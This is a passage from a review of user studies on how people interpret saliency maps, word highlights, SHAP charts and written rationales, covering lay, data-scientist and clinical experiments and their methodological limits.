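The prior, $P(c \mid x)$, is how strongly the reader believed, before seeing the map, that the model had chosen answer $c$. The likelihood, $p(e \mid c, x)$, is how well the reader thinks the map fits that answer.

For the likelihood, Yang and colleagues borrowed a law from the psychologist Roger Shepard. In 1987 Shepard showed that people extend what they have learned about one thing to other things less and less as the similarity falls, and that the decline is roughly exponential. If $e^P_c$ is the map that the reader would draw for answer $c$, then

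$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\bigl[-\lambda\,(1 - \mathrm{sim}(e, e^P_c))\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{sim}(e, e^P_c) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\, e^P_{c,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e^P_{c,i})^2}}$$

where $i$ runs over the pixels. The similarity is 1 when both maps have the same pattern of shading and 0 when they have no shaded place in common. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily a poor match counts against an answer.

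As an invented example, suppose a photograph shows a husky beside a dogsled on snow, and a reader has to guess whether a model labelled it "husky" or "dogsled". The reader starts out 80% sure of "husky". To justify "husky" they would shade only the dog, and to justify "dogsled" only the sled. With $\lambda = 5$, three different maps would lead to these beliefs:

| What the map shades | Similarity to the "husky" drawing | Similarity to the "dogsled" drawing | Belief in "husky" |
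|---|---|---|---|
| The dog | 1 | 0 | 99.8% |
| The sled at full strength, the dog at three quarters | 0.6 | 0.8 | 60% |
| The snow | 0 | 0 | 80% |

In the middle row, the ratio of the two likelihoods is $e^{-2}$ to $e^{-1}$, or 0.135 to 0.368, so the belief in "husky" is $0.8 \times 0.135 / (0.8 \times 0.135 + 0.2 \times 0.368) = 0.60$.

The map in the bottom row highlights the snow, which should make a reader wonder what the model has learned. But the formula predicts that the reader will expect "husky" exactly as before, because the snow fits neither answer better than the other. The formula only compares the two answers, so it can't represent the suspicion that the model works in a way the reader never imagined.

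### Testing the theory

Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs and a standard image classifier, which had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 wrongly. For each photograph, participants saw two labels and had to say which one the classifier had assigned. One label was correct. The other was the classifier's label if it had made a mistake, or otherwise a class it often confused with the correct one. A control group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and another 46 also saw saliency maps.

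Separate groups drew the maps that people would expect. For the correct label, 65 people circled the object, and for the wrong label, 72 people circled the regions they believed "the robot" had attended to. The researchers took the prior from the control group's answers and the likelihood from the averaged drawings, and fitted only $\lambda$ to the answers of the people who saw maps. The table shows how often participants predicted the classifier's answer.

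| | Without a map | With a map |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 86% | 83% |
| Classifier wrong | 33% | 47% |

Without maps, participants expected the classifier to choose the correct label in 73% of trials, although it was right on only about a third of the photographs. Maps helped them anticipate its mistakes, but they still missed more than half. On 33 of the 89 photographs, the maps made participants' predictions worse.

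The results supported all six preregistered hypotheses. The full formula predicted people's answers better than a version that ignored the map, one that compared maps by summing pixel differences, and one in which the likelihood did not have to rise steadily with similarity. Across the photographs, predicted and actual agreement with the classifier had a Spearman correlation of 0.86, though Yang and colleagues had not preregistered that analysis.

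The 0.86 probably overstates how well the theory explains the reading of maps. The prior came from other people's answers to the same photographs, so the formula would have predicted a good deal without any map. Whether the classifier was right and whether participants had a map are enough to account for 65% of the variation in agreement. A fairer test is to compare the full formula with the version that ignored the map. The full formula's average squared error was lower by 0.014, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.024. This is good evidence that people compare a map with what they would have drawn, but it doesn't show that doing so determines most of what they conclude.

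The evidence for the other half of the theory is less direct. People who expect the correct label may be projecting their own judgement onto the classifier, or they may think that image classifiers are accurate. These photographs can't separate the two explanations because people find them easy to label. Photographs that people tend to get wrong would be a better test. The researchers also excluded people whose drawings differed most from everyone else's, including 95 of the 160 who drew for the correct label. The formula therefore compares each map with a consensus drawing, which may differ from what a particular reader would have drawn.

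### Misreading shaded words

Shaded text seems to leave less to interpretation than a photograph, because readers can see exactly which words are coloured and how strongly. Schuff and colleagues tested whether people judge a word's importance by its colour alone. They showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with words shaded in different reds. The workers rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to a sentiment classifier. The shades were random, so no real pattern could guide the ratings. A statistical model then separated the effect of colour from the effects of other factors.

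Colour had by far the largest effect, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Ratings were lower in longer sentences and rose gradually over the session. They also depended on a word's rank within its sentence as well as its own shade, which suggests that people judged colours against each other and not on a fixed scale.

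Words with strongly positive or negative meanings also received higher ratings than neutral words with the same colour. Schuff and colleagues interpret this as substitution, in which people asked how much a word mattered to the model partly answered how much it would matter to them. One participant rated a full stop only 3 out of 7 despite its red shading, because they could not see why it would be important. A reader who did the same with "great service thanks Monday" would underrate "Monday", the word they most need to notice.

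The effect of word length appeared again among 25 German speakers who rated words for a fact-checking model, and among 60 people who saw real Integrated Gradients scores. The evidence for the sentiment effect is weaker, because the effect did not reappear with the real scores and the German study did not test it. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, confirmed the effect of word length with 100 new participants and sentences from Wikipedia. They also found that the shading of one word changes how important the next one seems. In a phrase such as "New York", strong colour on "New" can make "York" seem more important, whereas strong colour on an unrelated neighbour can make a word seem less important. These patterns differed somewhat between random shades and SHAP scores, so the direction of the effect is less certain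 than its existence.

Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections. The first replaced the shading with a bar chart that gave every word a bar of the same width, which eliminated the effect of word length. The second darkened words that people were likely to underrate and lightened those they were likely to overrate. This removed the drift over the session but introduced a different, equally distorting length bias. Neither correction removed the effect of a word's rank. Simple changes to the display can therefore fix some misreadings, but they don't stop readers from relying on their own opinion of the words.

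### Judging whether a map fits an object

Readers of image maps must also decide whether a blob of colour counts as "on" an object. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, studied this judgement on its own. In each of 60 trials, a participant saw nine renderings of one Grad-CAM map, each with a different cutoff or colour range, and picked every one that captured a named object. Of the 90 participants, 30 saw heatmaps, 30 contour lines, and 30 masks that only separated important regions from unimportant ones. The researchers chose imperfect maps so that the right answer would be debatable.

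Participants were more forgiving of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little, even though the instructions asked them to check that the shading was largely limited to the object. They accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine renderings when the map extended beyond the object and 2.41 when it covered only part of it. For the maps that extended too far, they accepted an average of 4.24 renderings as contours, 3.90 as heatmaps and 2.63 as masks. Contours and heatmaps show degrees of importance, which apparently allowed people to dismiss the weaker shading around the object.

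People also accepted maps with compact patches more readily than maps with scattered ones, especially when the shading spilled over, so maps with nearly the same intersection over union could get very different verdicts. The choice of display made more difference when the overlap was better. Each 0.1 increase in intersection over union went with about 0.8 more accepted renderings for contours and heatmaps, but only 0.4 more for masks.

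This tolerance is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a model relies on the background, because viewers tend to accept maps that Boggust and colleagues call context dependent, such as the one of the streetcar and its tracks. However, Zhao and colleagues asked only about the fit between a map and an object. A person who accepts the fit might still wonder about the tracks if asked what the model had used.

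### The feeling of having understood

A map or a ranked list explains a single output, but people often use a handful of them to infer how the whole model works, and may feel that they understand it better than they do. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this feeling the illusion of explanatory depth. They found that people lowered their ratings of their own understanding of everyday devices and natural phenomena after having to explain them.

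Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion among people without technical training who used SHAP scores. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk of default. Red shading marked details that raised the estimate, and blue marked those that lowered it. Participants could also load more requests and try invented ones. Forty people took part with a moderator present and 107 took part online. At several points they rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7.

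| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the estimates without shading | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the shaded table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After explaining the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the test, participants predicted the model's estimates for new requests. They got an average of 2.85 answers right with a moderator and 2.66 online, compared with 1.86 for guessing. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the shaded table.

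The shading made online participants feel they understood the model better, but only by 0.42 points. Their final rating was well below the one they had given before they saw any shading, so a large part of their overconfidence did not come from the explanations. The study also had no group that took the test without shading, so it can't show how much the shading taught people. Its most worrying result is that the online participants' confidence fell significantly only when they saw their scores, not when they explained the model or struggled with the test questions.

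Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their remarks suggest how the illusion arises. They built general rules from a few striking rows, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, which overlooked the effect of another feature. Some assumed that more dependents must always push the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when this was not so. SHAP shading makes such mistakes easy because it gives each feature a single number that includes its interactions with other features. The participants were again judging the model by the rules they would have used themselves.

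### Data scientists and their tools

Technical training helps with these problems but doesn't solve them. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five used charts of SHAP scores. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its charts show the model itself. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. Participants found an average of 2.5, if any expression of doubt counts as a discovery, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

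For one of the problems, the researchers had replaced the real age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, so the predictions spiked at 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. Another saw it and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Some participants also trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the normal charts. The rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features were at the top of the ranking and the most important at the bottom. This second group was less confident that the model was reasonable, so the content of the charts did affect their judgment. But they found the explanations about as reasonable as the first group did, and rated the model about as ready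 for deployment. Across both groups, roughly two-thirds rated it ready to some degree.

Many participants relied on intuition or on the model's performance figures, so these ratings only partly measure how people read the charts. The direct questions about the charts are better evidence. Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe the axis that showed the scores for an individual prediction, and only 1.9% could do so for the ranking of features over the whole dataset. About half did not understand these axes at all, and many of them thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels.

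Participants who could not read the scores could still invent explanations from the feature names. One approved of a model that gave widowed people a higher chance of a large income, reasoning that they were more likely to have inherited assets. Another, looking at a rearranged chart, thought it made "actual sense" that a college education, a full-time job and a spouse were signs of a high income. People with more experience in machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Those who used the generalised additive model read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP.

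### What a sensible map should change

Readers who expect a model to resemble them tend to take a sensible-looking map as confirmation. How much it should raise their confidence depends on how often a model that works differently would produce an equally sensible map. Suppose a reader is 70% sure that a model relies on the evidence they would use themselves. Such a model produces a sensible map 90% of the time. If the reader assumes that other models do so only 20% of the time, one sensible map raises their confidence from 70% to 91%. If the true rate for other models is 80%, their confidence should rise only to 72%.

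The higher rate is realistic for some faulty models, such as the four-word model on reviews that don't mention Monday, or Adebayo and colleagues' faulty X-ray classifiers on images without the hospital tag. A reader who sees only sensible maps can't tell from them which of the two rates applies.

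## Whether highlights help or mislead people in experiments

People can misread a highlight and still make the right decision, so researchers also measure what people do with explanations. An explanation misleads people if it causes them to accept more of a model's wrong outputs, predict the model's behaviour less well, or trust the model more without performing better. To test for any of these effects, researchers must compare these people with others who see the same outputs without the explanation.

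People can accept more of a model's wrong answers and still become more accurate. If a model is right 80% of the time and a person 60%, Jin and colleagues' formula gives a joint accuracy of 70% when the person accepts right and wrong answers at the same 50% rate. If a highlight raises that rate to 90%, the person accepts nearly twice as many wrong answers, but joint accuracy rises to 78%. Always following the model would give 80%.

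*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies in which explanations brought people's performance closer to the model's, but in every one the model would have done better alone. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time unaided and 74.6% with the model's help, while the model was right 87.0% of the time. Whether such a result counts as a benefit depends on whether one compares it with unaided people or with the model alone.

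### Why satisfaction ratings cannot settle the question

Asking people whether an explanation helped them is easier than testing them, but the two methods can give different results. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared three kinds of map using ratings, tests and mathematical scores. Their 166 participants were information technology graduates. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw three photographs from one class, each with its saliency map, estimated the classifier's accuracy on that class, and predicted which of six more photographs it would label correctly.

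| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backprop | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Mathematical scores on which it did best (out of 7) | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Satisfaction and trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Grad-CAM users estimated accuracy better than both other groups, and they judged single photographs better than LIME users. Neither the ratings nor the mathematical scores, which favored Guided Backprop, would have led a developer to choose Grad-CAM. Kares and colleagues had no group without maps, so their results can't show whether even Grad-CAM was better than no map. After two practice rounds, 96% of participants agreed that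 they understood well how to evaluate a classifier with the maps, but participants then misjudged more than a third of the photographs.

Trust can also depend on what the reader already knows. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors whether they would recommend image classifiers. Each classifier came with a highlighted image and a score from 0 to 1 for how faithfully the highlight represented the model. In one task, telling male from female monarch butterflies, the researchers taught only the students which features to look for. The students then tended to trust models whose highlights fell on those features, while the doctors' trust depended more on the faithfulness score. Not all the results for untaught participants were statistically significant. Knowing the subject apparently led people to give little weight to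 a direct warning that a highlight misrepresented the model. The classifiers were imaginary, so the experiment measured only trust.

### Predicting what a model will do

If an explanation conveys how a model works, people who have seen it should be better at predicting the model's answers to new inputs. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 1,150 people recruited online, of whom 723 passed screening. Each participant saw five images with the classifier's answers, predicted its answers for seven new images, and went through this cycle three times. For most participants, the first five images also came with saliency maps made by one of six methods. Nobody saw maps for the seven new images, because a map could give away the answer.

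For each task, one comparison group saw no maps, and another saw maps of whatever was eye-catching in the image, which a program drew without using the classifier. The second group's results show whether any map would help just by making people pay more attention.

Each of the three tasks had about 30 people per group. In the first, a classifier told huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't separate by shape. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the classifier had mislabelled. The table gives the percentage of the classifier's answers that participants predicted correctly, averaged over the three tests. Asterisks mark results significantly better than those without a map.

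| Map shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Eye-catching regions | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8* | 60.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4* | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 74.0* | 85.0* | 55.6 |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the image) | 74.9* | 82.6 | 55.4 |
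| Grad-CAM | 82.5* | 82.6 | 53.7 |

The 21-point gain from Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves is among the best evidence that saliency maps can help. Participants had to work out the rule from the maps and then apply it without them, so they had learned something about the classifier. But no method helped on the foxes, and Grad-CAM had the lowest average of all. Colin and colleagues conclude from the eye-catching maps that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Their figures support this only weakly, since scores with those maps were slightly lower in two tasks and slightly higher in the third.

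Colin and colleagues found that the best predictor of when maps fail was how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. Showing which region the classifier uses is enough when the location reveals the rule, as with snow behind a husky, but not when the classifier uses the ears of both kinds of fox. Faithfulness, which they measured with a deletion test, did not predict which methods helped people, and the visual complexity of the maps did not explain the failure on foxes. The similarity explanation is plausible, but the correlation draws on only three tasks, which also differed in their images and in how accurate the classifier was.

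An earlier experiment also had mixed results. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi and colleagues compared people who saw saliency maps with people who did not. The maps helped participants notice some features the network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its answers for new images.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) gave people with machine-learning experience two tasks that developers might face. In the first, participants chose the better of two networks for detecting trains and buses, one of which had been trained on mislabelled images and actually detected cars, vans and trucks. In the second, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a network's answer. Some participants saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps, while others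 saw "oracle" maps, which the researchers drew by simple rules to point strongly to the right answer. Each kind of map appeared either only with the 32 practice examples or with the test questions as well.

People without maps chose the better network 67.8% of the time, and the groups with maps ranged from 48.9% to 80.0%. Both extremes came from SmoothGrad. For blurring, the score without maps was 56.9%, and the scores with maps ranged from 54.2% to 68.1%. After correction for multiple comparisons, no difference was significant, even for the oracle. The analysis covered only 42 people, in seven groups of five to seven, so it could easily have missed a large benefit or harm.

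Participants' descriptions of the networks are more informative. In the blurring task, the network never changed its answer if it had originally found no train or bus. Five of the six people without maps mentioned this rule, compared with 3 of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM and 4 of the 12 who saw the oracle. One Grad-CAM user thought the network had trouble with vehicles seen at certain angles. The maps may have drawn attention to details of each image and away from a pattern visible in the answers alone. In the other task, the oracle seemed to help. Five of its 12 users noticed that one network mistook cars for trains and buses, compared with one of the six people without maps.

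### Deciding whether to accept an answer

Most users see a model's answer and have to decide whether to accept it, rather than predict what it will be. Bansal and colleagues studied this decision in three tasks with 1,626 people. In two of them, participants judged whether a beer or book review was positive, using a model that was right on 84% of the 50 reviews. The third used 20 questions from a law school admission test, on which the model scored 65%. The researchers matched the model's accuracy to that of unaided people, so that the person and the model could each correct the other's mistakes. Participants earned bonuses for accuracy and learned after every question whether they had been right.

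The main comparison group saw the model's answer and its confidence, but no explanation. Other groups also saw highlights, either of the words that LIME ranked as most important for the model's answer or of words for both possible answers in different colours. In some groups, one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases instead of LIME. For the admission test, the explanations were short written arguments based on a preparation book.

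On beer reviews, people working alone averaged 82% accuracy, those who saw the model's answer and confidence averaged 89%, and those who also saw LIME highlights for that answer averaged 88%. No explanation significantly improved on confidence alone in any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and the admission test, explaining only the model's answer tended to raise accuracy when the model was right and lower it when the model was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out. Phrases picked by a person did not significantly improve accuracy either, though on beer reviews 70% of people who saw them found the model's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

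The confidence figure was hard to improve on because it already distinguished the model's more reliable answers from its less reliable ones. In both sets of reviews, the model was right on 24 of the 25 it was most confident about and on 18 of the other 25. Someone who accepted all the confident answers and judged the remaining beer reviews alone, with the usual unaided accuracy of 82%, would be right on 89% overall. Participants who saw only the model's answer and its confidence also reached 89%, although unaided people may do worse than 82% on the reviews where the model is less confident.

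Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about a review, people who saw highlights for its answer were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to people, who may then have learned to rely on it less. The researchers also showed people evidence for the opposite answer whenever the model's confidence was low. People followed the model less in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly, perhaps because doubting the model's answer didn't help them find the right one.

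All this assumes that people read the explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) made the same assumption in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, but their data led them to question it. Their participants read a table of facts about a university student, predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out, saw the suggestion of a system that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and made a final choice. Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw the important facts highlighted in colour in the table, shown in a bar chart or described in writing.

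In one case, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in the explanation telling participants to choose the option that was clearly wrong. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. The researchers concede that they hid it too well, and they put it in the easiest case, where the system agreed with everyone's first choice. But in 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the system's suggestion and explanation, and they took about half as long when the system agreed with them as when it disagreed. So if a user and the system made the same mistake, the user would barely check a sensible explanation for it.

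Across all 283 participants in the analysis, accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the final one, about the same as the system alone. When the system's answer differed from theirs, people switched to it 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Written descriptions were the most persuasive to people with no experience of AI, who followed them in 76.7% of cases when the system was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the descriptions did almost nothing to help them tell good advice from bad. This comparison is tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis, and the written descriptions and bar charts came from a later round that used a different system.

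### Highlights that people find helpful

Developers often hope that more human-like highlights will solve these problems. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, tested this by asking people to provide the highlights. Forty participants answered questions about short encyclopedia passages and either marked the words that explained their answers or wrote an explanation. Another 136 people then each judged whether eight answers, four of them wrong, were correct. Each person saw one kind of explanation or none. The researchers told all 136 that an AI had produced the answers and explanations.

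The machine highlights came from the language model BERT and two methods, Integrated Gradients and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score back through the network from the answer to the words. The highlights covered only the top 15 words, about as many as people had marked. One passage explained that Genghis Khan received the title Khagan only after his death. Asked which title he was given posthumously, BERT answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", and the LRP map highlighted "posthumously declared". The highlight looks relevant to the question but supports the wrong answer.

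| Highlights | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| None | 79.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.8% |
| LRP | 72.5% |
| Marked by people | 71.9% |
| Only the answer itself | 71.7% |

Participants rated the human highlights as significantly more helpful than those from either machine method, and 1.2 points higher than Integrated Gradients on a five-point scale. But people who saw the Integrated Gradients highlights judged the most answers correctly, and people who saw no highlights did almost as well. None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Each group had only about 15 people, so the experiment can't rule out that the human highlights moderately reduced accuracy, or that they had no effect.

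Participants also rated highlighting only the answer as significantly more helpful than either machine method, and its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the human highlights. This suggests that participants valued seeing where in the passage the answer was, which saves time but gives little help in deciding whether the answer is right. Participants also made faster judgements with the answer-only and human highlights than with Integrated Gradients.

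Across all conditions, including those with written explanations, people correctly judged 95% of the right answers but only 52% of the wrong ones. People who reported more trust in the AI tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.38), as did those who gave higher ratings for satisfaction (−0.25) and helpfulness (−0.26). Pafla and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a good explanation helps people when the answer is right but makes them more likely to accept a wrong one. They also suspect a confirmation bias, in which people approve of highlights that match the words they would have chosen.

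The correlations fit this account, but they have other explanations. Half of the answers were wrong, so people inclined to distrust AI had an advantage regardless of their view of the highlights. People who missed an error also had no reason to rate its explanation as unhelpful. The human highlights explained people's answers, including their mistakes, so the experiment shows how readers respond to plausible highlights, but not to plausible highlights that are also faithful to a model.

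### Written arguments for and against an answer

Free-text rationales can persuade people even on matters of common sense. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible answers to everyday questions were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). GPT-4o wrote one argument for each answer and one against it. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the answer to be rated was a bedroom. The argument for it was that bedrooms are quiet and private, and the argument against it was that people often share them. The table gives average ratings for two sets of questions, one about social situations and one about general knowledge.

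| Argument shown | Social, right answer | Social, wrong answer | General, right answer | General, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |

Arguments against an answer lowered its plausibility rating by up to 1.4 points. Arguments in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible but right answers less plausible, which narrowed the gap between them from 1.76 to 1.03 points on the social questions and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the other questions. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious may make people doubt it. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, and the overall effect of supporting arguments on the social questions fell just short of statistical significance.

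The researchers assigned the positions that GPT-4o argued for, so these texts didn't explain its own decisions. But readers often can't tell whether a free-text rationale describes how a model reached its answer or only argues for that answer. If a model can write persuasive arguments for either side, a persuasive rationale is weak evidence that its answer is right.

### What separates the positive results from the negative ones

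Mixed results are common in this field. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. Of the 47 that included a comparison without maps, 55% found a benefit on at least one measure, 30% found harm on at least one, and 70% found no effect on at least one. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many studies found different effects in different conditions. They give weak and strong studies equal weight, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of performance.

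The choice of saliency method made surprisingly little difference across these studies, and the task mattered more. Maps helped more often when people had to judge the model, for example by predicting its answers or finding its biases, than when they had to classify the image themselves. They usually helped people judge the model only when it was wrong, and usually helped people classify the image only when the model was right.

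A likely reason for this reversal is that people start out expecting a model to be correct, as Yang and colleagues found. Seeing an unexpected highlight can correct that expectation and help them predict a mistake. Someone classifying the image may instead take the highlight as support for the model's answer, which helps only if that answer is right. This would also explain the beer review results, where highlights increased agreement with the model whether it was right or wrong.

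The successful experiments also gave people useful information they lacked. In the husky task, participants saw several examples, and a few maps highlighting the background were enough to reveal the classifier's rule. Maps gave no such help to Adebayo and colleagues' participants, who had to discover an unknown cue in the training data. In the review tasks, highlights could add little because people could already read the whole text and use the confidence figure to judge when to be careful.

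Even a map that contains the right information may suit only some images. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues showed people only the regions of a photograph that a method had selected, and asked them to name what the photograph showed. Grad-CAM's regions worked well for indoor scenes and landscapes but badly for single objects, while XRAI had the opposite pattern. The selection seems to matter much less when people can see the whole photograph. Müller and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people classified complete images no better with maps than without them, whether the maps marked highly relevant or completely irrelevant regions.

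## Whether heatmaps help or mislead clinicians

Most participants in the experiments above were students or people recruited online. Doctors know far more about the images they read, so they might be better at noticing a heatmap that makes no medical sense. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which healthcare professionals evaluated explanations of medical-imaging systems. In 37 of them, the explanations were attributions, usually heatmaps. The table covers the studies that measured each outcome directly.

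| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection against wrong predictions | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop doctors from accepting wrong predictions, and five of those had 16 participants or fewer. Neither of the two positive results came from an ordinary heatmap. In one study, doctors saw similar past cases instead of highlights, and in the other they saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis.

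The other four results are less encouraging. Sixteen orthopaedists were no more accurate when coloured saliency maps accompanied the AI's predictions. Six clinicians who saw scores for medical concepts and typical examples became more confident in both right and wrong predictions. Among 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer, accuracy fell when the researchers added maps of the tumour's location to a plain confidence score. In the study by Ud Din and colleagues, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time. The paper gives this figure once for deliberately misclassified cases and once for predictions in general, so it is unclear how often the clinicians followed wrong predictions.

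The rest of the evidence is also thin. Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten evaluators or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. The largest of those eight tested 118 people who were not medical experts, although the review counts them among its 861 clinicians. In another of the eight, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood an AI system's output, which is a reason to discount the favourable ratings of understanding.

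Doctors don't always like saliency maps. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, showed 47 neurosurgeons five ways of explaining software that outlines anatomy during pituitary surgery. The saliency map had the lowest mean satisfaction, 3.62 on a five-point scale, and a map of the software's certainty had the highest, 4.18. The saliency map's ratings were not significantly lower than those of two other displays. The displays were mock-ups, and the surgeons made no decisions with them.

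### Help from the AI and help from the explanation

Ud Din and colleagues found positive results in 23 of the 34 studies that measured diagnostic decisions. But they accepted studies that compared AI plus an explanation with either the same AI without an explanation or no AI at all. When the comparison is with no AI, the improvement may come from the AI's answer rather than the heatmap.

This happened with the study of 35 neurosurgeons whose heatmap ratings Jin and colleagues later reanalysed. The surgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map. Ud Din and colleagues list this among the positive results for explanations because of the full 6.0-point rise, but they note elsewhere in the review that the gain from adding the map was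 not statistically significant. The prediction accounts for 5.2 of the 6.0 points. Even the remaining 0.8 may not be due to the map, because the surgeons always saw it last, after more time with the scan. Surgeons also changed some decisions in response to the explanations, and 31% of those changes were for the worse.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* has a similar problem. Three radiologists read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM and then again with it, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. The paper credits the heatmaps, but with only two readings in a fixed order, the study can't separate their effect from that of a second look. A heatmap centred on a tumour also shows the radiologist that the model has probably found one, and where. If the radiologists didn't have the model's output in the first reading, that information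 alone could have produced the gain.

Other positive results come from studies that tested only correct advice, a limitation that *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges. In such a study, an explanation that led people to accept every answer without thinking would look like a complete success. The same caution applies to a chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, annotations on the image significantly improved the performance of internal medicine and emergency physicians, while radiologists improved only slightly. The title of Gaube and colleagues' paper specifies that these physicians benefit from "correct" explainable advice.

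### Trials that included wrong advice

Wrong advice can affect even very experienced radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions from a supposed AI were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell when the suggestion was wrong, from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

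Screenshots published by Medical Xpress (2023) show that the interface included a heatmap readers could turn off. The heatmap did not prevent the problem, but the experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it can't show whether readers would have done better or worse without the heatmap.

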